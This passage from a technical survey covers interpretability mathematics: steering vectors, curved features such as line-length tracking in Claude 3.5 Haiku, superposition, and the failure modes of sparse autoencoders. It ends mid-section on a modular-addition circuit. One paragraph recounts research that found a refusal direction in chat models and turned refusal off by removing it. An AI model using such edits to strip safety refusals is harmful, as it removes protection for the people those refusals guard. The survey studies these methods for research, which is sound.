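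Training gives no reason to choose the dot product. Rotating the toy model's activations left its outputs unchanged, and at a model's last layer we can apply any invertible matrix without changing the outputs if we also transform the unembedding vectors by its inverse transpose. Yao and colleagues point out that in attention we can likewise multiply $W_Q$ by an invertible $\Lambda$ and $W_K$ by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ without changing any score. The function that the model computes therefore doesn't determine the angle between two queries. Whether a linear representation exists may depend less on these choices. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

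### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose the inner product at the last layer. There the probability of a word $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda$ is the activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector for $y$. This gives a reader for number immediately:

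$$\log \frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{are}) - \gamma(\text{is})\big)$$

If the differences for all such pairs of words are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma_W$, then that vector reads the concept $W$.

A good steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ should change $W$ without changing any concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$. That means $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0$ and $\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$. For instance, number and tense can vary independently, but "English or French" and "English or Russian" cannot.

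A causal inner product is one that makes the readers of independent concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues proved that, if there are enough independent concepts, this inner product converts each reader into its steering vector. To estimate it, they assumed that independent concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, and they took the simplest one:

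$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top M^{-1} b, \qquad \bar\lambda_W = M^{-1}\bar\gamma_W, \qquad M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$$

Here $M$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every word counted equally.

Consider a vocabulary of four words in two dimensions. The vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" are (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Going from singular to plural adds (2, 0) in both tenses, so (1, 0) reads number. Going from present to past adds (2, 2) for both numbers, so (1, 1) reads tense. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

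$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The steering vector for number is $M^{-1}(1, 0)^\top = (1, -1)$. The tense reader returns $1 - 1 = 0$ on this vector, but it returns 1 on (1, 0). Starting from the activation (0, 0), where all four words are equally likely, the two additions have these effects:

| Word | Before | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (1, −1) |
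|---|---|---|---|
| is | 25% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| are | 25% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| was | 25% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| were | 25% | 77.6% | 44.0% |

Adding either the reader or the steering vector raises the probability of a plural verb from 50% to 88%. Adding the reader also raises the probability of the past tense from 50% to 88%, but adding the steering vector does not change it.

### Evidence from Llama 2

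Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, using pairs of words such as "accept" and "accepts" or "Austria" and "Vienna". For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

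They also tried steering the model by adding growing multiples of the male-to-female steering vector to its activations on texts such as "Long live the", which it would normally continue with "king". At the largest multiple, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" was no longer in the top five. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose steadily as the multiple grew, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

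Most pairs of independent concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports the same near-perpendicularity for nonsense categories, for joy and sadness (which should point in opposite directions), and for untrained unembedding vectors. Multiplying by $M^{-1}$ spreads the word vectors apart, and the cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$ anyway.

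The objection also weakens the finding about "King" and "king". At the last layer, the change in their log-odds is exactly the steering vector's dot product with $\gamma(\text{King}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, which would be small for almost any unrelated pair. The left-out pairs are better evidence, because random vectors would not line up with a direction computed from other random vectors. The objection also does not apply to another test, in which the French-to-Spanish direction, computed only from pairs of words, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones.

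The choice of inner product mattered less in Llama 2 than the theory suggests, because most independent concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. This was not true in another model, Gemma-2B.

### How reliably steering works

People mostly steer in a model's middle layers, where the theorems of Park and colleagues do not apply. In a common method called contrastive activation addition, researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, one showing the desired behaviour and one not, and average the differences between their activations:

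$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

They then add a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream while the model is writing.

In the best-known success, recounted by Levine, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each of several open chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. They could turn refusal on or off by adding or subtracting this direction. Yao and colleagues note that the experimenters added the vector at its original length, but scaled it to length one when removing its component from the activations. Unlike addition, removal requires a reader to measure the component, and the experimenters used the ordinary dot product with the vector. Both edits worked, but this does not establish that the reader and the vector are the same object.

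Steering is much less dependable for other behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) stud

ies steering in the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering helps on average for many behaviours, but on some prompts it does nothing or has the opposite effect. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along $v$. So steering tends to work where the concept varies roughly along a line. These are correlations in one model from 2023, but they are a reason to check both properties before relying on a steering vector.

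Braun also compared seven styles of prompt for computing $v$. The styles produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, yet the vectors worked about equally well. A possible reason can be seen in the four-word vocabulary, where the vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) are 45 degrees apart but have the same effect on number, so a test that measures only number cannot distinguish them.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measured the side effects. They call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", and propose taking many small steps $\Delta\lambda$ instead, each solving

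$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon w,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. The 2023 method counted every word equally and so gave one fixed steering vector. Here the direction changes along the way. They proved that, under certain conditions on the probe and the probabilities, the resulting path changes the target concept with the least possible disturbance to the rest of the distribution.

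They tested this on Gemma-3-4B, among other models. In one example, a text about what it costs taxpayers ended with "to build and", and they tried to shift the next word from forms like "maintain" to forms like "maintains". Adding the probe's weights eventually did this, but along the way it moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". The new method moved probability directly from one verb form to the other. When the researchers used a difference between average activations instead of a probe's weights, ordinary addition also often moved little probability to unrelated words, as expected, since such a difference is already a vector of the right type.

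Their earlier work had measured log-odds, which can hide this kind of leakage. If we add the word "and" to the four-word vocabulary, with the vector (0, 0), every word starts with a probability of 20%. Adding (1, −1) still leaves the odds of past against present unchanged, but it lowers the probability of "and" to 13.9%.

The new method applies only at the last layer and requires a good probe. As of September 2026, Levine still described steering in general as often brittle and unreliable.

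### Days of the week and the length of a line

Some concepts do not vary along a line. Researchers found that GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. We can place day $k$ at $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$, starting with Monday at $k = 0$. A linear function can still detect any one day, since Monday, for instance, is the only day whose first coordinate is above 0.7. But there is no single vector that we can add to every day to get the next day.

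Getting from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the same vector to it gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is well outside the circle, is still closest to Thursday, and has turned slightly towards Wednesday. Moving forward one day from any starting day requires a rotation by a seventh of a turn.

The circle still fits in a plane, and an invertible linear map sends planes to planes, so Yao and colleagues treat such a concept as a two-dimensional linear feature. Similar shapes appear in models trained on arithmetic. For example, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found discs and tori in networks that add numbers modulo 59.

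*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, is the most detailed study of a curved feature. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives text as tokens, without a view of the page, so it has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

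The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a concept lies along a line.

A helix shows how both findings can be true. On the curve $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$, the third coordinate equals $t$. But if we increase only that coordinate, we leave the curve, and any later computation that relies on the first two coordinates will still use the old value of $t$. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a curve is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and using a single dimension, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

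To check that the model uses the curve, they took a prompt in which the next word, "aluminum", would not fit on the line. The line already contained 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count $c$, doing this at the last two tokens and in three early layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

At the second-to-last token, the researchers used counts six characters lower. Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model started a new line. Deleting the subspace had a large effect when the correct next token was a line break and little effect otherwise.

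Several experiments from 2026 compare steering in a straight line with steering along a curve. One model in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) predicts images of a car on a hill. Steering the model along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, but steering in a straight line made the car jump to its destination. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering pushed a language model's predictions far from the intended distribution of numbers, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

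Methods of this kind have usually needed labelled examples and advance knowledge of whether the values form a cycle or a sequence. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned the geometry without either and reliably steered the model to the target answer on four arithmetic tasks.

### A definition of "feature"

Defining a feature as a direction in activation space does not cover all these cases, but a broader definition does. It starts with a choice of model, location inside the model and collection of texts, because Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only relative to such choices.

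Let $z$ be a property of the text, such as the number of the subject, the day of the week or the character count. Let $m(z)$ be the average activation over texts with a given value of $z$, chosen so that texts with different values are otherwise alike. The property is a feature at that location if it meets two conditions:

- A simple function can recover $z$ from the activation on new texts.
- Replacing $h$ with $h + m(z') - m(z)$ changes the model's output as if the text had the value $z'$, and has little other effect.

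For a property with two values, $m(\text{plural}) - m(\text{singular})$ is an ordinary steering vector. For the days of the week, the points $m(z)$ lie on a circle, and for line length they lie on the curve in six dimensions. The definition doesn't use angles or lengths, so it doesn't depend on the choice of an inner product. A property can meet each of the two conditions more or less closely, so a researcher has to report how well it meets them.

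The texts need to be otherwise alike. If, for example, most of the plural sentences in the collection were in the past tense, $m(\text{plural}) - m(\text{singular})$ would partly encode tense, and adding it would cause the same problem as adding (1, 0) in the four-word vocabulary.

The definition also requires someone to have thought of the property first. Gurnee and colleagues initially tried to study line breaks using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found the right quantities only after using a sparse dictionary, a list of directions learned from the activations without labels.

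## How a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and whether they can be recovered

Researchers usually give a sparse dictionary far more directions than the activations have coordinates because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ perpendicular directions. If a model whose vectors have a few thousand coordinates represents millions of concepts, many of the concepts' directions must overlap. The overlap could do little harm if any one text involves only a few of the concepts.

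Superposition would explain why many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Brains have such neurons too. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in a sitcom.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. When we rotated the toy model of verb agreement by 45 degrees, both coordinates mixed the grammatical numbers of the two nouns, although there were only two features in two dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes networks in which several features happen to share a neuron because of the random starting weights, even though each could have had its own. Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language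 models as a hypothesis.

### A network small enough to inspect

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic produced superposition in very small networks, where the features are known in advance. The input is a list $x$ of $m$ feature values between 0 and 1. The values are independent, and each is usually zero. A matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, where $d < m$, compresses the list to an activation $Wx$, and the network then tries to restore the list:

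$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^\top W x + b\right)$$

The column $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L(W,b) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^m I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\right],$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, the activation is $x_1 - x_2$, and the network's ReLU outputs are $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These equal the original features unless both are on at once. If each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability $p$, the unexplained share of each feature's variance is $p/(1-p)$, or about 1% when $p$ is 1%. Without the ReLU, the best linear function of $x_1 - x_2$ explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on both rare features and a nonlinear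 decoder.

In larger versions, training gave some features their own dimension, made others share dimensions and dropped the rest, depending on how rare and how important each feature was. The directions of the features that shared dimensions formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, five directions of length one are spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with its direction. If only features 1 and 2 are on, with value 1, the reading of feature 1 is 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 instead of 1. All the readings for three cases are:

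| Features on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU leaves only the active features nonzero in the first two rows, with values of 0.69 for feature 1 in the first row and 1 for features 1 and 2 in the second. In the third row, only feature 2 remains nonzero, even though features 1 and 3 are the active ones. No decoder could fix this, because the sum of directions 1 and 3 points exactly along direction 2, so the activation is the same as if feature 2 alone had the value 0.62.

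Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a simple test for when this kind of reader works, assuming that features are either 0 or 1 and all directions have length one. For each direction, the test adds the $k$ largest positive dot products with other directions to the sizes of the $k-1$ most negative ones. Some choice of biases identifies the active features correctly whenever there are at most $k$ of them if and only if this total is below 1 for every direction. For the pentagon, $k=1$ gives 0.31, which passes, but $k=2$ gives 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 1.43, so the pentagon is only guaranteed to work for one feature at a time.

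### Room for many directions

Spaces with thousands of dimensions are much roomier than a plane. Pick $m$ vectors at random, with every coordinate equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that two of them have a dot product larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair is this far from perpendicular is below

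$$m^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This is at most 1 if $m \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, so a set of that many nearly perpendicular vectors exists. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this guarantees $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, vectors, and doubling the dimension squares that number.

The overlaps cannot all be as small as we like, however. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) includes a short proof of the classical limit, due to Welch. Let $G = W^\top W$ be the matrix of all dot products between $m$ directions of length one. Its eigenvalues add up to $m$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least $m^2/d$. This is also the sum of all the squared dot products. Subtracting the $m$ products of vectors with themselves and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

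$$\text{average of } (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \text{ over } i \ne j \;\ge\; \frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}.$$

For five directions in a plane, the limit is 3/8, and the pentagon reaches it exactly.

### Recovering the active features

Nearly perpendicular directions are only useful if the model can recover the features from their sum. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix whose $m$ columns are the feature directions, and let $x$ be a list of feature values of which at most $s$ are nonzero. Recovering $x$ from $y = \Phi x$ means solving $d$ equations in $m$ unknowns, which normally have infinitely many solutions. Finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is computationally intractable in general. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts, Donoho, Candès and Tao worked out the conditions under which an efficient method succeeds in the early 2000s. The resulting field is called compressed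 sensing.

The condition is that $\Phi$ roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Restricted isometry of order $k$, with distortion $\delta$, means that every vector $x$ with at least one and at most $k$ nonzero entries satisfies

$$1-\delta \;\le\; \frac{\|\Phi x\|^2}{\|x\|^2} \;\le\; 1+\delta.$$

The theorem, in the form that Levine gives, is that if $\Phi$ has this property of order $2s$ with $\delta < 1/\sqrt{2}$, then every $x$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries is the unique solution of

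$$\min_z \sum_i |z_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi z = \Phi x.$$

This is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. A suitably scaled random matrix has the property with high probability once $d \ge C s\log(m/s)$ for some constant $C$. With a million features, of which 50 are on at a time, $s\ln(m/s) = 50 \ln(20{,}000) \approx 495$, so about $495C$ dimensions are enough.

Each transformer layer multiplies by matrices and applies simple nonlinear functions, rather than solving a convex problem. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a dimension of roughly $s^2 \log m$ to read every combination of $s$ active features with a small fixed error. For the same million features, that is about 35,000 dimensions, again ignoring constants.

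A linear map followed by a ReLU can recover many more active features on typical inputs than in the worst case. If the directions are as evenly spread as possible, each pair has a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. In the worst case, the interference from $k$ active features adds up to $k/\sqrt{d}$, so $k$ can only be of order $\sqrt{d}$. If the active features are chosen at random, most of the interference cancels out, leaving about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that $k$ can then be of order $d/\log m$. For a million ideally spread directions in 10,000 dimensions, their formulas guarantee recovery of any 50 active features and allow roughly 700, up to a constant factor, in the random case.

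Computing with features takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem of Adler and Shavit about computing, for each pair in a list of pairs of yes/no features, whether both features are on. If a network of fixed depth and precision must be able to do this for any list of a given length, with weights chosen to suit the list, that length can be at most about $d^2/\log d$. So even if a model can store exponentially many features, it cannot compute exponentially many arbitrary new ones.

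### When nobody knows the directions

Compressed sensing assumes that we know $\Phi$. For a trained model, we have only activations $y$ and have to find both the directions and the feature values. This problem is called dictionary learning.

Fitting the activations well does not settle the answer. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$\Phi x = (\Phi A^{-1})(Ax),$$

so the dictionary $\Phi A^{-1}$ with values $Ax$ fits just as well as the original. Sparsity can exclude most of these alternatives, since $Ax$ usually has many more nonzero entries than $x$. It cannot exclude changes to the order or scale of the features, which are harmless.

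A classical version of the uniqueness theorem has three conditions:

- At most $s$ features are on at a time.
- Any $2s$ columns of $\Phi$ are linearly independent, so two different sets of feature values never give the same activation.
- The data include enough varied examples of every combination of $s$ features.

The data then determine the dictionary up to order and scale. Levine notes that there are also versions for noisy data.

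A language model cannot meet the last condition literally, because a million features have more than $10^{235}$ combinations of 50. Later theorems need far fewer combinations, but they all need some variety. If two features always appear together with equal strength, we observe only the sum of their directions. If they always appear together but their strengths vary independently, the data fill part of a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane fit equally well. Features in real text co-occur constantly. For example, every text that mentions Paris also mentions a city.

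### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for dictionary learning in language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network. Given an activation $h$, it computes one coefficient for each direction in its dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

These coefficients are called latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model may really have. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of $D$:

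$$\hat{h} = Dz + c$$

Training adjusts $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise the average over many activations of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The columns of $D$ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the columns longer and the coefficients smaller.

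The penalty also makes the learned coefficients slightly too small. For $h = (1,1)$, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct coefficients (1, 1) give a loss of 0 + 0.2 = 0.2, while (0.95, 0.95) give a lower loss of 0.005 + 0.19 = 0.195. Newer designs avoid this. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

A more serious problem is that the penalty can change the directions. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each feature has the value 0 or 1. The second feature appears alone in a fraction $p$ of texts and together with the first in a fraction $q$. We keep the first dictionary direction correct, tilt the second by an angle $t$ towards it, and allow coefficients of either sign. Every activation can still be rebuilt perfectly, and the total of the coefficients' sizes in these texts is

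$$p\,(\sec t + \tan t) + q\,(\sec t + 1 - \tan t) \qquad (0 \le t \le 45^\circ).$$

At $t = 0$, the slope of this expression is $p - q$, so tilting lowers its value whenever the second feature appears with the first more often than without it. The expression is then smallest when $\sin t = (q-p)/(q+p)$, with $t$ capped at 45 degrees. If $q = 3p$, the learned direction is off by 30 degrees. If the features are independent and each is on less than half the time, $q$ is smaller than $p$ and this problem does not arise.

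If the second feature never appears alone, the tilt reaches 45 degrees. For example, the first feature might be "begins with S" and the second "is the word *short*". The dictionary with the lowest loss represents "short" by a single diagonal direction, and the latent for "begins with S" does not fire on that word. Researchers call this absorption, and Shi and colleagues describe a real case in the model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected most words beginning with S but did not fire on "short", while another did. When the experimenters deleted the second latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5.

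### Millions of latents

Sparse autoencoders have found interpretable directions in very large models. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million directions, or latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active, and another of 16 million on GPT-4. But the Gemma Scope paper, which introduced an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders, warns that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

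Models trained on board game moves allow a stricter test, because the state of the board is known. In a chess model, the best autoencoder dictionaries scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised model of the same design. The chess model's dictionaries had therefore captured something it learned. But linear probes trained on labelled examples scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of the model's information about the board.

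Larger dictionaries may not solve this. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that a dictionary of $K$ directions left unexplained followed $0.186 + 2.708\,K^{-0.317}$. This gives 22% for a million directions and levels off at about 19% as $K$ grows. That limit is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with activations containing something other than a sparse sum of directions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the activations that track line length lie on a curve, which a dictionary can only approximate with many separate directions.

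Dictionaries can also divide one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues drew data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions and found that a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 directions achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. A finer dictionary therefore does not necessarily reflect finer structure in the model.

The opposite problem, mixing, can happen when an autoencoder is allowed too few active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports an experiment with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 features on at a time. Autoencoders learned the true directions exactly when they were allowed 11 active latents, but when they were allowed only 5, they blended features that tended to occur together, even though there was room for every feature to have its own dimension. In a language model, nobody knows the right number of active latents.

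An autoencoder can fit its data well without finding the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. The TopK design recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the result depends heavily on the design. A researcher who doesn't know the true directions can't tell from the reconstruction error whether an autoencoder has found them.

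### Disagreement between runs and random controls

If an autoencoder finds the model's real features, training it again from a different random start should find the same ones. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Pythia-160M, using autoencoders with 4,096 directions and 40 latents active at a time. When they paired the most similar directions from two runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.81. Agreement on which latents were active was worse. Of the latents active in either run, only about 40% were active in both, so the runs shared roughly 23 of their 40 active latents.

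Allowing negative coefficients raised this to 63% but slightly worsened the fit. Another design, with a more powerful encoder, reached 99.7% agreement on artificial data made from random directions. On Pythia, the same design had the best fit but only 37.5% agreement. Success on artificial data is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a language model.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a control on real activations. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values, or kept its directions close to them, and trained only the rest. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores:

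| Test | Fully trained | Random or nearly random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a latent is active from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a named concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property of a thing through the latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These tests are evidently poor at showing whether the learned directions are the right ones. A plausible description of a latent is especially weak evidence, since latents with random directions receive descriptions that are almost as accurate. But training does find something that a more demanding test can detect. When dictionaries were tested on whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of changing a name in the prompt, one with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

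Practical results have been weak too. In one comparison of methods for steering models and detecting concepts, sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods such as prompting, fine-tuning and probes. In another study, ordinary logistic regression was better on average than classifiers based on sparse autoencoders, whether data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or inputs had changed. Unlike a probe, however, a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, as in the study of line breaks.

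### Recovery theorems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent theorems describe when an autoencoder finds the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true directions are optimal when features become so rare that two are almost never on at once, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy the dot-product condition, so the theorem does not cover a million features in a few thousand dimensions.

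*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability without assuming a particular probability distribution for the data. The proof requires that each activation contain few features, that features be strong enough when present, that their directions be well separated, and that different features rarely occur together. The last requirement is the least likely to hold for language.

Nelson and colleagues proved a theorem with a weaker requirement on co-occurrence. Two latents may appear together often, but not always, and for each latent there must be pairs of texts that share that latent and no other. The coefficients must also vary enough, and the dictionary must approximately preserve the lengths of the latent combinations that occur in the data. If two autoencoders meet these conditions and both reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, they agree on their directions and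 latents up to order and sign. Any disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

On Pythia, the error was still about 17% of the activations' squared length, so the theorem guarantees little there. Agreement between runs also doesn't make a direction correct. In the example with $q = 3p$, two runs could agree perfectly on a direction that is wrong by 30 degrees.

Even a stable dictionary may not be enough. Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some dictionaries, two different encoders can rebuild the activations equally well while activating different latents. *Honest Physical-Support Inference after Latent Dictionary Learning* (2026) points out that the same small error in a dictionary can be irrelevant for detecting a broad feature but decisive for telling which of its narrower versions is present. A safety monitor with such an error could detect that a text is about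 chemistry but miss that it is about a nerve agent.

One way forward is to study which solutions minimize the loss when the data do not satisfy these assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have in ordinary dictionary learning, without assuming that the data came from sparse features. It does not cover the effects of the autoencoder's encoder.

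### Two open problems

Levine's list contains two problems on superposition, posed in September 2026. Neither appears to have a published solution as of early December.

**MAIS-03, the geometry and identifiability of superposition.** Activations have the form $y = \Phi x + \xi$, where the columns $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of $\Phi$ are feature directions of length one, $\xi$ is noise, and the sparse values $x$ belong to features that tend to occur together. We estimate the dictionary by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i|x_i|$, over all dictionaries with columns of length one. When does every minimiser recover the true directions, up to order and scale, and when does it merge features that co-occur? The answer should be in terms of the sparsity, the number of samples, the correlations between features, and the coherence

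$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

The tilted direction above comes from a very small case, with two perpendicular features, no noise and unlimited data. In that case, the true directions stop being optimal when $q$ exceeds $p$. The problem is to find the corresponding boundary when many overlapping features are correlated in complicated ways. Researchers could use such a result to decide which of their latents to trust, if they could estimate the correlations without already knowing the features.

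**MAIS-04, training for interpretability.** The aim is to build networks whose features are easier to recover. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as a result of what an architecture permits, which designers could restrict. The problem is to find the lowest loss that a matrix $W$ can reach in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with features that appear rarely and independently, when the coherence of $W$ is at most $\mu$ after its columns are scaled to length one. This loss should be expressed in terms of $\mu$, how rare the features are, and the numbers of features and neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues relate coherence to the number of active features that a ReLU reader can identify, but they do not determine the lowest loss.

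As a first case, Levine proposes to prove or refute that a training penalty on the average of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ lowers the coherence of the minimiser, compared with training on the task loss alone. This is hard because the average can reach its minimum even when one pair of vectors overlaps completely.

For example, suppose a model stores four equally important features in a plane, only one feature is ever on at a time, the columns have length one, and there is no bias. The loss is then proportional to the sum of $\max(0, w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ over all pairs, so negative dot products add nothing to it. The loss is zero only when neighboring directions are 90 degrees apart. The average squared dot product of this arrangement is 1/3, the smallest value that Welch's limit allows, so adding the penalty does not change the best arrangement, however strong the penalty is. The coherence stays at 1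 because opposite directions have a dot product of −1, although other arrangements of four directions bring it down to 0.71.

The penalty does not lower the coherence in this special case, but the toy model also lets the biases and the column lengths vary, and allows several features to be on at once. Whether the penalty helps under those conditions is still open.

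## What algorithm a trained network has learned

A circuit is the part of a network that turns features into an answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as a subgraph of neurons and the weighted connections between them. The best-understood circuits come from small networks trained on algebra, where a researcher can try every possible input and already knows what a solution could look like.

The standard task is addition modulo $p$, in which we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. For example, 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7. We train the network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that "3" and "6" are numbers.

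### Adding by rotating

One way to solve the task is to place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. Choose a whole number $k$, called the frequency, and let $\omega = 2\pi k/p$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent $a$ by $(\cos \omega a, \sin \omega a)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. Compute the position of the sum from the addition formulas:

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$
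$$\sin\omega(a+b) = \sin\omega a\cos\omega b + \cos\omega a\sin\omega b$$

3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score

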